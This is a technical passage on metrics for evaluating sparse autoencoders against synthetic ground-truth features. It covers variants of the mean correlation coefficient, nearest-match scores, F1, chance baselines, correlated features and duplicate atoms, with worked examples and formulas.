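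| First latent, paired with "dog" | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Second latent, paired with "golden retriever" | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The two versions penalize different latents. The first latent has a perfect atom but fails to fire on one dog in four. The second detects retrievers perfectly, but its atom is misaligned. The atom's direction matters more for adding a concept to a network's activations or removing it, and accurate firing matters more for detecting when the concept is present.

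#### A perfect dictionary with a low score on activations

O'Neill and colleagues ran an experiment in which MCC on directions was 1 by construction, because they gave each method the true dictionary and had it infer only the latent values. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE encoder, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and a search for the best latent values for each input separately. The search did best, but its MCC on activations peaked at around 0.75.

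Part of the explanation is that a simple encoder can't separate overlapping features perfectly. Suppose latent 1 has to match the strength of feature 1 both when that feature is alone and when feature 2 is also active. An encoder that takes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU can only do this if feature 2 adds nothing to the weighted sum for latent 1. The same holds for every other pair, so the encoder would have to recover all 16 features without interference, which is impossible in 8 dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues prove this in general and call the shortfall the amortisation gap. Their proof requires the encoder to get every sparse combination right, so it shows that a gap exists but not how large it is on typical data.

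Another part is probably due to sign. The strengths in this experiment come from a normal distribution centered on zero, so half of them are negative, and a latent with a ReLU can't be negative. Even a latent that copied every positive strength exactly and was zero otherwise would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. For the ReLU encoders at least, a score near 0.75 is therefore not as bad as it looks.

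#### Entangled latents with a high score on activations

The version on activations can also be too generous. Correlated features are the main cause, because a latent that mixes two features that usually occur together tracks both of them well. If a latent is the sum of two equally variable features whose correlation is $\rho$, its correlation with either one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\,.$$

For a latent that is the same half-and-half mixture of two features, this gives 0.71 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.95 when their correlation is 0.8.

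Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested this with encoders they built by hand, so that failed training couldn't explain the results. Each latent mixed several factors, the paper's term for the underlying signals. As they increased the correlation between the factors, MCC rose to as much as 0.97, even though the latents remained mixed. More data doesn't help, because the score relies on the factors varying independently.

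This matters for synthetic data that imitate language. In the dog example, the correlation between the two features is 0.46 because every retriever is a dog. The version that compares directions avoids this problem because the angle between an atom and a feature doesn't depend on which features occur together. Correlated features can still lead the SAE to learn the wrong atoms, but this shows up in the cosine similarities.

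#### Smaller differences

The MCC score also depends on which correlation is used. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. Between a signal and its square, it is 0.97 if the signal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0 if the signal is symmetric around zero. Khemakhem and colleagues explain MCC with an example in which the recovered signals are the squares of the originals in swapped order, and they are not quite right to describe the two sets as perfectly correlated once the order is corrected. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a second variant of MCC that uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. This variant gives a score of 1 to any distortion that preserves the order of the values, so the square would score 1 for the signal between 0 and 1 but not for the symmetric one.

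Matching on a sample can inflate the score, because the pairing is chosen to maximize correlations, including accidental ones. Khemakhem and colleagues avoid this in their image experiments by choosing the pairing on one half of the test data and calculating the score on the other half. This doesn't work for the version on directions, because each atom is a single vector, not a sample of measurements. The versions also treat dead latents differently. A latent that never fires still has an atom, which the version on directions includes like any other, but its value is always zero, so its correlation with any feature is undefined.

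O'Neill and colleagues' formula mixes the two ideas, because they define MCC with Pearson correlations for the dictionary as well. Taken literally, this means correlating the coordinates of an atom with those of a feature. Unlike cosine similarity, Pearson correlation first subtracts the average coordinate from each vector, which in effect removes one dimension. With 768 dimensions, the effect would be too small to notice. With two, only one dimension is left after the subtraction, and the result is useless. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 but a correlation of −1.

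The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide for the SAE software library SAELens, defines MCC as a mean of absolute cosine similarities but refers readers to O'Neill and colleagues for the details.

### Nearest-match scores

Conjecture's 2022 experiments used a simpler score, the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature, it takes the cosine similarity of the closest atom, and then it averages over the features. Nothing prevents the same atom from being the closest one to several features. One can also start from the atoms and look for the closest feature, which gives a second score:

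$$S_{\text{features}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(w_j,d_i),\qquad S_{\text{atoms}}=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\max_i\,\cos(w_j,d_i).$$

In the example with two atoms and two features, $S_{\text{features}}$ is 0.85, because atom 1 is the closest to both features, and $S_{\text{atoms}}$ is 0.875, because feature 1 is the closest to both atoms. $S_{\text{features}}$ measures how close each feature is to its nearest atom, so it can be high even if the dictionary has many useless atoms. $S_{\text{atoms}}$ can be high even if the dictionary lacks many features, because it only measures how close each atom is to its nearest feature. An SAE with 4,096 perfect and distinct atoms on SynthSAEBench-16k would have an $S_{\text{atoms}}$ of 1 but an $S_{\text{features}}$ of only about a third, since three quarters of the features have no atom of their own.

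MCC cannot exceed the nearest-match score that starts from the shorter list, if both treat sign the same way. The best pairing includes every item on the shorter list, and no item can get a better partner than its nearest match. The difference between the two scores is how much the ban on reuse lowers the score. It is 0.05 in the example if we start from the atoms, and it can be much larger when many atoms closely match the same feature.

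A nearest-match score is much faster to calculate than MCC because it needs only the largest entry in each row or column of the similarity table. Conjecture's researchers also used it to compare learned dictionaries of different sizes, finding the nearest match in the larger dictionary for each feature in the smaller one. They reasoned that dictionaries can go wrong in many different ways, so two that agree are probably both right. This comparison differs from pairwise MCC only in how it matches features, and shared errors weaken the argument in the same way. The researchers also knew that their score did not account for redundant copies of a feature.

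### F1 for the firing of a latent

The version of MCC on activations combines two questions, whether a latent fires on the right inputs and whether it has the right value when it does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure only the firing. For each latent, they find the true feature closest to its atom, using absolute cosine similarity, and treat the latent as a detector for that feature. An input counts as a true positive (TP) if the latent and the feature both fire, as a false positive (FP) if only the latent does, and as a false negative (FN) if only the feature does. Then

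$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. The 81% for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent was a precision. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on. $F_1$ is high only if both are high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average it over all latents.

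In the dog example, the first latent never fires without a dog, so its precision is 1. It misses the retrievers, so its recall is 0.75 and its $F_1$ is 0.86. The second latent's atom lies exactly halfway between the two features, so a tiny change in direction determines which one it is scored against. Its $F_1$ is 1 as a retriever detector, but only 0.40 as a dog detector because it detects a quarter of the dogs. A latent's $F_1$ therefore depends on its atom as well as its firing. This is a weakness of the method, because a low value can mean that the latent detects something other than the feature closest to its atom.

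The average $F_1$ counts any latent value above zero as firing, so a latent that responds faintly to many wrong inputs loses as much precision as one that responds strongly to them. A high $F_1$ is also easier to get on common features. A latent that fires on every input gets an $F_1$ of 0.57 for a feature present on 40% of inputs, but only 0.001 for one present on one input in 2,000.

$F_1$ is also where a confusion of names is most likely. In machine learning, "MCC" often stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, another score for yes-or-no detectors. It includes the true negatives (TN), the inputs on which neither the latent nor the feature fires, which $F_1$ leaves out:

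$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}\,.$$

SAELens prints the mean correlation coefficient as "MCC" in the same list as precision, recall and $F_1$, where a reader would expect the Matthews coefficient. The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so the first latent's 0.84 in the table above is also its Matthews coefficient as a dog detector. But the Matthews coefficient describes a single detector, ranges from −1 to 1, and involves neither a pairing nor a comparison of directions.

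### Whether sign should count

The absolute value in the MCC formula makes sense in independent component analysis, where a recorded signal swings above and below zero. Reversing both the signal and the direction in which it enters the mixture leaves the recording unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data which version is the original. The same holds for the toy data of O'Neill and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, where feature strengths are negative half of the time. O'Neill and colleagues accordingly say that one can recover the strengths only up to sign flips.

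Most SAEs, however, have latents that can't be negative, so each latent can move the reconstruction only in the direction of its atom. To reconstruct a feature whose strength can be positive or negative, the SAE needs two latents with opposite atoms, one for each sign. Either atom is then a fair match for the feature, so it is right to accept both directions. But a one-to-one pairing can match the feature to only one of the two latents, so the other can only be paired with a leftover feature.

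In SynthSAEBench-16k, the strengths are never negative either, so the absolute value is hard to defend. If a feature can only add $+d$ to an activation, an atom along $-d$ points in the opposite direction, yet its cosine similarity of −1 becomes 1 in the score. Data of this kind contain the sign information that the absolute value discards. Khemakhem and colleagues use non-negative values in one of their theorems to rule out rotations of the recovered signals, because a rotation would push some values below zero.

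An SAE can reconstruct the data exactly with a reversed atom. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 whenever it fires. The SAE can add $d$ to its offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ and use a latent with the atom $-d$ to subtract it exactly when the feature is absent. This latent contributes 1 to the MCC. It also contributes 1 to the version on activations, since the correlation is −1 before taking the absolute value. Only $F_1$ is low, with a value of 0, because the latent and the feature never fire together.

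Sparsity makes this solution unlikely for rare features. If a feature is present on one input in 2,000, a latent that fires when the feature is absent would be active nearly all the time. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench-16k fires on about 40% of inputs, so the reversed latent would fire on about 60%, and the loss of sparsity is small. For a feature present on more than half of inputs, the reversed latent would be sparser. Any distortion of MCC from reversed atoms is therefore likely to come from a few very common features, at least in data where most features are rare.

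When neither the strengths nor the latents can be negative, the experimenter can leave out the absolute value and find the best pairing using signed cosine similarities, which Conjecture's nearest-match score also used. A reversed atom then contributes −1 if it has to be paired with its own feature, or a value near zero if another feature is free. Calculating the score both ways requires only a second run of the matching algorithm, and a clearly lower signed score would indicate that some atoms point the wrong way.

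## Chance levels, ceilings and other effects on the score

An MCC of 0 would require every atom to be at right angles to its matched feature. This hardly ever happens, even if an SAE has learned nothing, because the matching algorithm can search many features for one that happens to lie near each atom. Many SAEs also can't reach a score of 1, because training pulls the atoms of a narrow SAE away from the true features. To interpret a score, we need to know what a random dictionary would score on the same data and how high a good SAE could score.

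### The score of a random dictionary

Suppose an atom points in a random direction in $m$ dimensions. Its cosine similarity $x$ with any one feature has a probability density proportional to

$$(1-x^2)^{(m-3)/2},$$

which becomes narrower around zero as $m$ grows. Let $F_m(x)$ be the probability that the absolute similarity is at most $x$. If the $N$ features have independent random directions, the best of the $N$ absolute similarities is at most $x$ with probability

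$$F_m(x)^N .$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same distribution to calculate how much random features overlap. A random atom is in effect one more random feature, so its highest similarity to any feature is about the same as a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour.

The toy data of Song and colleagues have 16 features in 8 dimensions. The absolute similarity between a random atom and a given feature has a 4.4% chance of exceeding 0.68, but the chance that at least one of the 16 similarities exceeds 0.68 is $1-0.956^{16}$, or about 51%. A typical random atom therefore has a best similarity of about 0.68.

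A random atom's best similarity falls a lot as the number of dimensions grows, even when there are far more features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They chose 32 features per dimension because earlier synthetic tests typically had about two, which they considered too easy. A random atom's best similarity is still only about 0.36 in their data, and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k.

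One-to-one matching makes the chance level somewhat lower than these numbers, because two atoms can't share a feature. We can estimate how much lower by pairing the atoms one at a time, each with the most similar feature still unmatched, so that the first atom has every feature available and the last has only one. The Hungarian algorithm scores at least as high, so the expected MCC of a random dictionary lies between the result of this procedure and the best similarity when atoms can share features.

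| Data set | Features | Dimensions | Best similarity of a random atom | MCC of a random dictionary with one atom per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.15 |

These values are calculated for random directions, not measured. A common approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$, gives 0.16 for SynthSAEBench-16k, which is close, but 0.83 for the smallest data set, which is much too high. The exact distribution is safer for small toy data sets.

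The same score can therefore mean different things. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a standard SAE had a ground-truth MCC of 0.63 and a TopK SAE had 0.97. The 0.63 is within the range we would expect from random atoms, although it looks like partial recovery. On SynthSAEBench-16k, 0.63 would be more than four times the chance level. A middling score in a small toy experiment is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the score of a random dictionary.

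A random baseline takes almost no compute. The experimenter can draw a few random dictionaries of the same size and calculate their MCC, or calculate the MCC of the SAE before training if its atoms start in random directions. Korznikov and colleagues, who argue for random baselines in tests on language models, draw the directions either uniformly or with the same covariance as the activations. The second method gives a baseline that is harder to beat when a few common features account for much of the variance, because the atoms then tend to point partly towards those features.

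The random baseline also has to have as many atoms as the SAE. In Song and colleagues' toy setup, a random dictionary of 64 atoms instead of 16 would raise the baseline MCC to almost 0.8, because each feature could be matched with the best of about 64 candidates. A wider SAE may score higher for this reason alone.

The number of features with a close match is less sensitive to chance than the mean correlation coefficient, at least in high dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues report how many true features have an atom with a similarity above 0.8. In 100 dimensions, a random atom almost never comes that close to a feature. In 8 dimensions, a random dictionary of 16 atoms would have a match above 0.8 for about 14% of the features.

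The same calculation applies to pairwise MCC, with the second dictionary in place of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2b, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two random dictionaries of that size would have a pairwise MCC of about 0.09. High agreement between two SAEs of this size therefore can't be due to chance matching, although both SAEs can still have the same errors.

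### Chance correlations between activations

MCC on activations also has a chance level, which depends on the number of samples. Joshi and colleagues measured it with an encoder whose latents were random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the data. The true correlations between latents and factors were all zero, but the matching algorithm selects correlations that occur by chance in a sample.

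With $T$ samples, an accidental correlation typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt T$. If there are $L$ latents to choose from, the largest is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{T}} .$$

This is the shortcut from above with the number of samples in place of the number of dimensions. A latent's values over $T$ samples form a vector with $T$ entries, and so do a feature's strengths. Their Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of these two vectors after we subtract the average from each. If the data are normally distributed and unrelated, the centered vectors behave like random directions in $T-1$ dimensions, so the same shortcut applies.

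Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there are half as many latents as samples, and about 0.95 when the numbers are equal. They conclude that MCC is unreliable unless there are more than ten samples per latent.

The measured values are surprisingly high. For the ratio of one half, Joshi and colleagues list a theoretical value of 0.48, which corresponds to 10 latents and 20 samples. With 10 factors, that case is equivalent to matching 10 random atoms with 10 random features in 19 dimensions, which should give an MCC between 0.34 and 0.42. They attribute the gap partly to the heavy tails of a t-distribution in small samples, but those tails belong to a transformed version of the correlation. The correlation itself can't exceed 1, and large values are rarer than under the normal approximation. Their theory therefore doesn't explain the reported 0.83.

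The ratio of latents to samples is also a poor guide to the chance level for large SAEs. According to the formula, the chance level grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of latents and falls with the square root of the number of samples. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples has the same ratio of one half, but its chance level is only 0.045 by the formula. Even with 410 samples, or about ten latents per sample, it is 0.20.

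Sparse activations can raise the chance level above the formula's value. For example, a feature and an unrelated latent might each fire on 5 of 10,000 inputs, as the rarest features in SynthSAEBench-16k do. If they happen to fire together once, their correlation is about 0.2. With 5,000 such features, at least one coincidence is almost certain, so the latent's best correlation is about 0.2, while the formula gives 0.04.

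Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score for a random encoder as well, with the same numbers of latents, samples and factors. This advice holds whatever the exact formula is. For sparse data, the random encoder should fire as rarely as the SAE does. Splitting the test data, as Khemakhem and colleagues do, also removes most of the effect, because accidental correlations rarely recur in new data. On synthetic data, the experimenter can instead generate more samples.

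More samples may help the SAE learn better atoms, but they don't change the chance level for directions, because a random atom is still just as close to its nearest feature.

### Correlated features

The effect of correlated features remains even with enough samples to remove the noise. Joshi and colleagues give an example with three factors of equal variance. The first is uncorrelated with the other two, which have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. One latent copies the first factor, and the other two latents are each the sum of the second and third factors, so nobody could use these latents to tell the second and third factors apart.

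The first latent contributes 1 to the total. Each of the other two is a half-and-half mixture and contributes $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, as in the previous section, so

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1+2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}}{3}.$$

The same encoder scores 0.80 when the two factors are uncorrelated and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9. A researcher who saw only the second score would probably conclude that the encoder had separated all three factors.

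Milder mixing is even harder to detect from the score. If one latent is the second factor plus half of the third, and the other is the third plus half of the second, the MCC is 0.93 at $\rho=0$. It dips to 0.91 at $\rho=-0.5$ and approaches 1 as the correlation nears either 1 or −1. The rise on the negative side matters little for sparse features, because two rare features can't have a strongly negative correlation. Two features that each fire on 5% of inputs and never together have a correlation of only about −0.05.

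For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues prefer $R^2$, the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the latents explains. In their experiments, $R^2$ doesn't change with the correlation because the regression can undo the mixing completely. This makes it as lenient as the version of MCC that first fits a linear map, and it can't show whether each latent stands for one concept. In the example with two identical latents, the regression can't undo the mixing, and $R^2$ also rises with the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.97 on average.

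The MCC computed on directions avoids this problem because it does not depend on how often features fire together. The corresponding dictionary has one correct atom and two atoms that point halfway between $d_2$ and $d_3$. If $d_2$ and $d_3$ are at right angles, each of these two atoms has a similarity of 0.71 with either feature, and the MCC is 0.80 whatever $\rho$ is.

If $d_2$ and $d_3$ overlap, though, their own cosine similarity $s$ takes the place of $\rho$, and an atom halfway between them has a similarity of

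$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

with each. In SynthSAEBench-16k, where nearest neighbours have a similarity of about 0.15, such an atom scores 0.76. In the toy of Song and colleagues, where 0.7 is typical, it scores 0.92. Crowded data therefore raise the scores of mixed atoms as well as those of random ones.

Correlation can still affect the directions indirectly, by changing what the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on a toy model in which they varied the correlation between one feature and four others. With a positive correlation, the SAE mixed some of the first feature's direction into the atoms for the other four. With a negative correlation, it mixed in some of the opposite direction. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

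When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations in SynthSAEBench while keeping L0 at 25, $F_1$ fell slightly, but MCC showed no consistent trend. They suspect that superposition and the feature trees, which are themselves an extreme form of correlation, have a larger effect than the random correlations.

### Features without an atom

Unmatched features don't lower the MCC. Joshi and colleagues showed this with an encoder that copied some of ten factors perfectly and dropped the others. The MCC was always 1.0, even when the encoder kept only one factor. For independent factors, $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number dropped, to about 0.1 with one factor left.

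In a later test, one factor was the cube of another, so dropping it lost no information. $R^2$ stayed near 1 when the encoder dropped only this redundant factor and fell when it dropped others. MCC was again 1.0 throughout, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless omission from one that lost information.

For SAEs, it makes sense to divide by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, because dividing by all 16,384 features would limit an SAE with 4,096 latents to a score of 0.25, even if every atom matched a feature exactly. But averaging over the latents makes MCC a poor basis for comparing SAEs of different widths.

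For example, suppose one SAE has 1,000 latents and all of its atoms are exact. Another has 4,096 latents, of which 2,000 have exact atoms and the rest have a similarity of 0.7 with their features. The first SAE has an MCC of 1 and the second has 0.85, although the second has recovered twice as many features exactly. If we divide by 16,384 instead, the scores are 0.06 and 0.21, and the order reverses. Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. Experimenters comparing widths should report both, or give the number of features recovered above a fixed similarity.

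An SAE can get a high MCC by learning only common features, which are usually easier to learn, and finding a rare feature instead doesn't raise the score. If an SAE has more latents than there are features, the leftover latents go unscored. Several latents may then share one feature, which the next section covers.

### The ceiling for a narrow SAE

An SAE with 4,096 latents could score 1 on SynthSAEBench-16k if each of its atoms matched a different true feature exactly. Training normally doesn't produce such an SAE, because a narrow SAE can lower its squared error by mixing features.

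Linear regression shows how this works even with a perfect encoder. Let $S$ be the set of features that have a latent, and suppose that every latent always has exactly the true strength of its feature. Only the decoder still has to learn. The atoms that minimise the squared error are

$$w_j=d_j+\sum_{i\notin S}\beta_{ij}\,d_i ,$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in a regression that predicts the strength of the missing feature $i$ from the strengths of all the features in $S$. If the missing features are uncorrelated with those in $S$, every $\beta_{ij}$ is zero. The decoder's offset then accounts for the average contribution of the missing features, and the atoms are exact. Otherwise, each atom tilts towards the missing features that tend to fire with its own.

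The feature trees make such a tilt likely. Suppose a parent feature fires with strength 5 and has four children, none of which has a latent. One child always fires with the parent, each of them a quarter of the time, with strength 4. When the parent is present, the average strength of each child is therefore 1, and when it is absent, the strength is 0. The regression coefficient is $1/5=0.2$ for each child, so the parent's atom becomes

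$$w=d_{\text{parent}}+0.2\,(d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4).$$

If the five directions are at right angles to one another, the similarity of this atom to the parent feature is $1/\sqrt{1+4\times0.2^2}\approx0.93$. The atom is about 22 degrees away from the parent feature, even though the latent fires exactly when it should and with exactly the right strength.

Chanin measured the overall effect on the benchmark by training a decoder with 4,096 latents directly on the true feature strengths. It reached an MCC of about 0.87. He reports this in a comment under his post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, and doubts that an SAE of this width can do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

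A reader of the post wondered how latents could fire almost exactly when they should while their atoms were still clearly misaligned, and suspected that the narrow width was responsible. The decoder experiment supports this explanation, since it shows a similar misalignment when the encoder makes no mistakes.

The best SAE in the original paper had an MCC of 0.78 on this benchmark. That is well short of a perfect 1, but almost nine tenths of the way from the chance level of 0.15 to Chanin's 0.87. The remaining distance to 1 comes from the combination of narrow width and squared error, so a better encoder alone probably won't close it.

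The 0.87 is a rough guide, however, because Chanin gives it in passing and doesn't say which 4,096 features he used. A different selection would leave out different features and change the tilt. The 0.87 also isn't a strict upper limit, because an imperfect encoder can sometimes produce a better atom. In the dog and golden retriever example, the first latent missed every retriever, so its atom pointed exactly along the dog direction.

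## When a dictionary has several atoms for one feature

When an SAE has no more latents than there are true features, its MCC is 1 only if every atom lies exactly along a true feature and no two atoms lie along the same one. A dictionary can meet the first condition but badly fail the second, which makes its atoms monosemantic but redundant. One-to-one matching then lowers the score just as it would if the atoms were mixtures, so a low MCC is not enough to conclude that an SAE's atoms mix concepts.

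### Three dictionaries for four features

If four features $d_1,\dots,d_4$ are orthogonal in four dimensions and an SAE learns four copies of $d_1$, the matching algorithm pairs one copy with $d_1$, for a similarity of 1. The other three copies must be matched with $d_2$, $d_3$ and $d_4$, and each has a similarity of 0. The MCC is therefore 0.25, even though every atom represents exactly one feature.

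Now suppose that another SAE has learned two pairs of atoms, each pair rotated by 40 degrees within the plane of two features:

$$w_1=\cos 40^\circ\, d_1+\sin 40^\circ\, d_2,\qquad w_2=-\sin 40^\circ\, d_1+\cos 40^\circ\, d_2,$$

and likewise for $w_3$ and $w_4$ with $d_3$ and $d_4$. Each atom has an absolute similarity of 0.77 with one feature and 0.64 with another, so none of them is monosemantic. The MCC is 0.77, three times that of the clean dictionary. Four random directions would average between 0.63 and 0.78, by the same estimate as in the previous section. In a space this small, 0.77 is nothing special, and the four perfect copies score far below chance.

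A third SAE has eight atoms, two exact copies of each of the four features. The formula divides by the number of atoms or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Here it divides by four, so the MCC is 1. Dividing by the number of atoms would give 0.5.

These scores follow a simple rule when all atoms are exact and the features are at right angles. If $K$ different features have at least one atom, then

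$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{K}{\min(L,N)} .$$

Overlap between features raises the score a little, because the extra copy of an atom can be matched to a neighbouring feature. Suppose an SAE on SynthSAEBench-16k has 4,096 atoms, made up of two exact copies of each of 2,048 features. One copy in each pair contributes 1 and the other about 0.15, so the MCC is about 0.57. An SAE with no duplicates would get the same score if each atom were 55 degrees away from its own matched feature.

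Joshi and colleagues address a closely related limitation by proposing that an encoder with more latents than factors should get the same score as a smaller encoder that recovers the same factors in the same form, apart from sampling error. They note that a score without this property may penalise an encoder merely for using several latents per factor. The property covers the eight-atom dictionary, but not the dictionary with four copies of $d_1$, which has lost three features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) similarly object that one-to-one matching assumes one latent per concept, while SAEs often split a concept among several.

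### What the copies cost

The 0.25 is a fair score for recovery, since the SAE found one of four features. Anyone using the SAE to list the concepts in a network would miss the other three. But 0.25 is a poor score for monosemanticity, because the atom of each of the four latents stands for a single concept.

If the SAE has enough atoms to represent every feature as well as the extra copies, the copies don't affect MCC. Joshi and colleagues confirmed this for MCC computed on activations, using hand-built encoders that contained rescaled copies of every factor. MCC and the other scores they tested stayed stable as they added copies. This result doesn't apply to an SAE with fewer latents than features, where each copy uses a latent that could have represented another feature.

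Copies can also share the work of a single feature. Suppose that a feature fires with probability $p$, always with strength 1, and that $r$ latents have its exact direction as their atom. Each time the feature fires, exactly one of these latents fires, and each gets an equal share of the occasions. A latent then fires with probability $p/r$, and only when the feature does. Its covariance with the feature is $\frac{p}{r}(1-p)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation

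$$\frac{\frac{p}{r}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\frac{p}{r}\left(1-\frac{p}{r}\right)p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{r-p}} .$$

Only one of the $r$ latents can be matched to the feature, so this correlation is the feature's contribution to MCC on activations. The table shows the correlation for a feature that fires on 10% of inputs.

| Latents sharing the feature | Similarity of atom and feature | Correlation of latent and feature | $F_1$ of each latent |
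|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

None of these latents fires when the feature is absent, and together they detect every occurrence of it. Yet the two versions of MCC differ by a factor of two when four latents share the feature. Something similar happens in language models, as with the two Arabic-script latents described in the first section.

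Joshi and colleagues measured the same kind of drop in MCC with codes they call distributed. One of their encoders represents a factor $z$ by $\sin z$ and $\cos z$, which together determine the factor, though neither is perfectly correlated with it. MCC was about 0.85 with two latents per factor and about 0.65 with ten, even though the encoder lost no information. MCC falls more slowly here than in the table, probably because sine and cosine carry some information on every input, while a latent that shares a sparse feature with others is inactive most of the times the feature fires.

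### Too many atoms and too few

Song and colleagues tested how a mismatch in size affects both kinds of MCC. They trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 synthetic activations, each with eight active features, and set $k$ to the correct value of 8.

| Atoms | True features | Ground-truth MCC | Pairwise MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 atoms for 80 features, the ground-truth score includes only the 80 atoms in the best pairing, while the pairwise score includes all 160. Song and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to selection ambiguity. Several atoms match the same feature about equally well, so separate runs can learn different dictionaries that are each valid.

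Copies alone don't produce this gap. Suppose again that the features are at right angles and all atoms are exact, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the numbers of copies of feature $i$ in two runs. Then

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1L\sum_i\min(a_i,b_i).$$

Two runs that both have two copies of each of four features get a pairwise MCC of 1. If one run has two copies of each and the other has three, one, three and one, the pairwise MCC falls to 6/8, or 0.75, though both runs still have a ground-truth MCC of 1. When the pairwise MCC is below 1 but both ground-truth MCCs are 1, the runs distribute their copies differently or some of the spare atoms aren't clean copies.

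A rough calculation suggests that the spare atoms account for most of the disagreement between runs. If the 80 best atoms match their features at 0.95 and their errors are unrelated, they match each other across runs at about 0.90. The 80 spare atoms must then average about 0.64 for the overall mean to be 0.77.

Song and colleagues also looked for the copies directly, in an SAE with 160 atoms for 40 features. They ranked the atoms by similarity to the true features and found that the similarity stayed high well past the 40th atom. If more than 40 atoms are each close to one of 40 features, some features must have more than one atom. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as high. In 20 dimensions, the number they list for related experiments, even a random atom has a similarity of about 0.5 to the closest of 40 features.

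The intersection ratio, another of their measures, tracks which atoms the matching algorithm picks. For two runs, they list the 80 atoms of the first run that match true features and the 80 atoms of the same run that best match the second run. The ratio is the share of one list that also appears on the other. It rose during training but did not reach 1. Two random lists of 80 out of 160 atoms would overlap by half on average, so the ratio's baseline is 0.5.

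In the experiment with 80 atoms for 800 features, ground-truth MCC divides by 80, so the 720 features without an atom don't lower the score. The low scores must therefore come from atoms that are inaccurate or displaced. Song and colleagues instead attribute them to the SAE's inability to represent all the features.

Chance also accounts for much of the score. Song and colleagues give full settings for a nearly identical experiment, with 20 dimensions and scores of 0.74 and 0.62. In 20 dimensions, 80 random atoms would have an MCC of about 0.67 with 800 random features, and two random dictionaries of 80 atoms would have an MCC between 0.49 and 0.56 with each other. The trained SAEs scored only slightly higher.

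In the same series, the experimenters divided the 800 features into clusters and drew each activation's eight active features from a single cluster. With 100 clusters instead of one, the runs agreed with each other more (pairwise MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67) but got no closer to the true features (ground-truth MCC stayed at about 0.74).

### How copies could arise

An SAE is unlikely to learn an exact copy of an atom when other features have no atom, because the copy adds no new direction and the latent could usually reduce the reconstruction error more by representing something else. A narrow SAE can also lower its squared error by mixing features, so a low score on SynthSAEBench-16k at the recommended width is more likely to come from mixing than from copies, though MCC alone can't confirm this.

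Once copies exist, the sparsity penalty may not remove them. Suppose a feature has strength 2. One latent with value 2 gives the same reconstruction and L1 penalty as two latents with the same atom and value 1 each. A TopK SAE discourages the second solution more, because it uses two of the $k$ available places. But if at most one copy fires on any input, the copies neither increase the L1 penalty nor take up extra places in a TopK SAE.

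Frequent features are the likeliest to get copies, because their errors contribute most to the loss. Song and colleagues studied this with 800 features in ten clusters of 80, whose probabilities followed a Zipf law. They drew a cluster for each activation and then eight features from it. After training an SAE with 80 atoms, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match atoms with features and counted how many atoms went to each cluster. The count $D_i$ roughly followed a power law in the cluster's probability $p_i$:

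$$D_i=L\,\frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}},\qquad \beta\approx1.4 .$$

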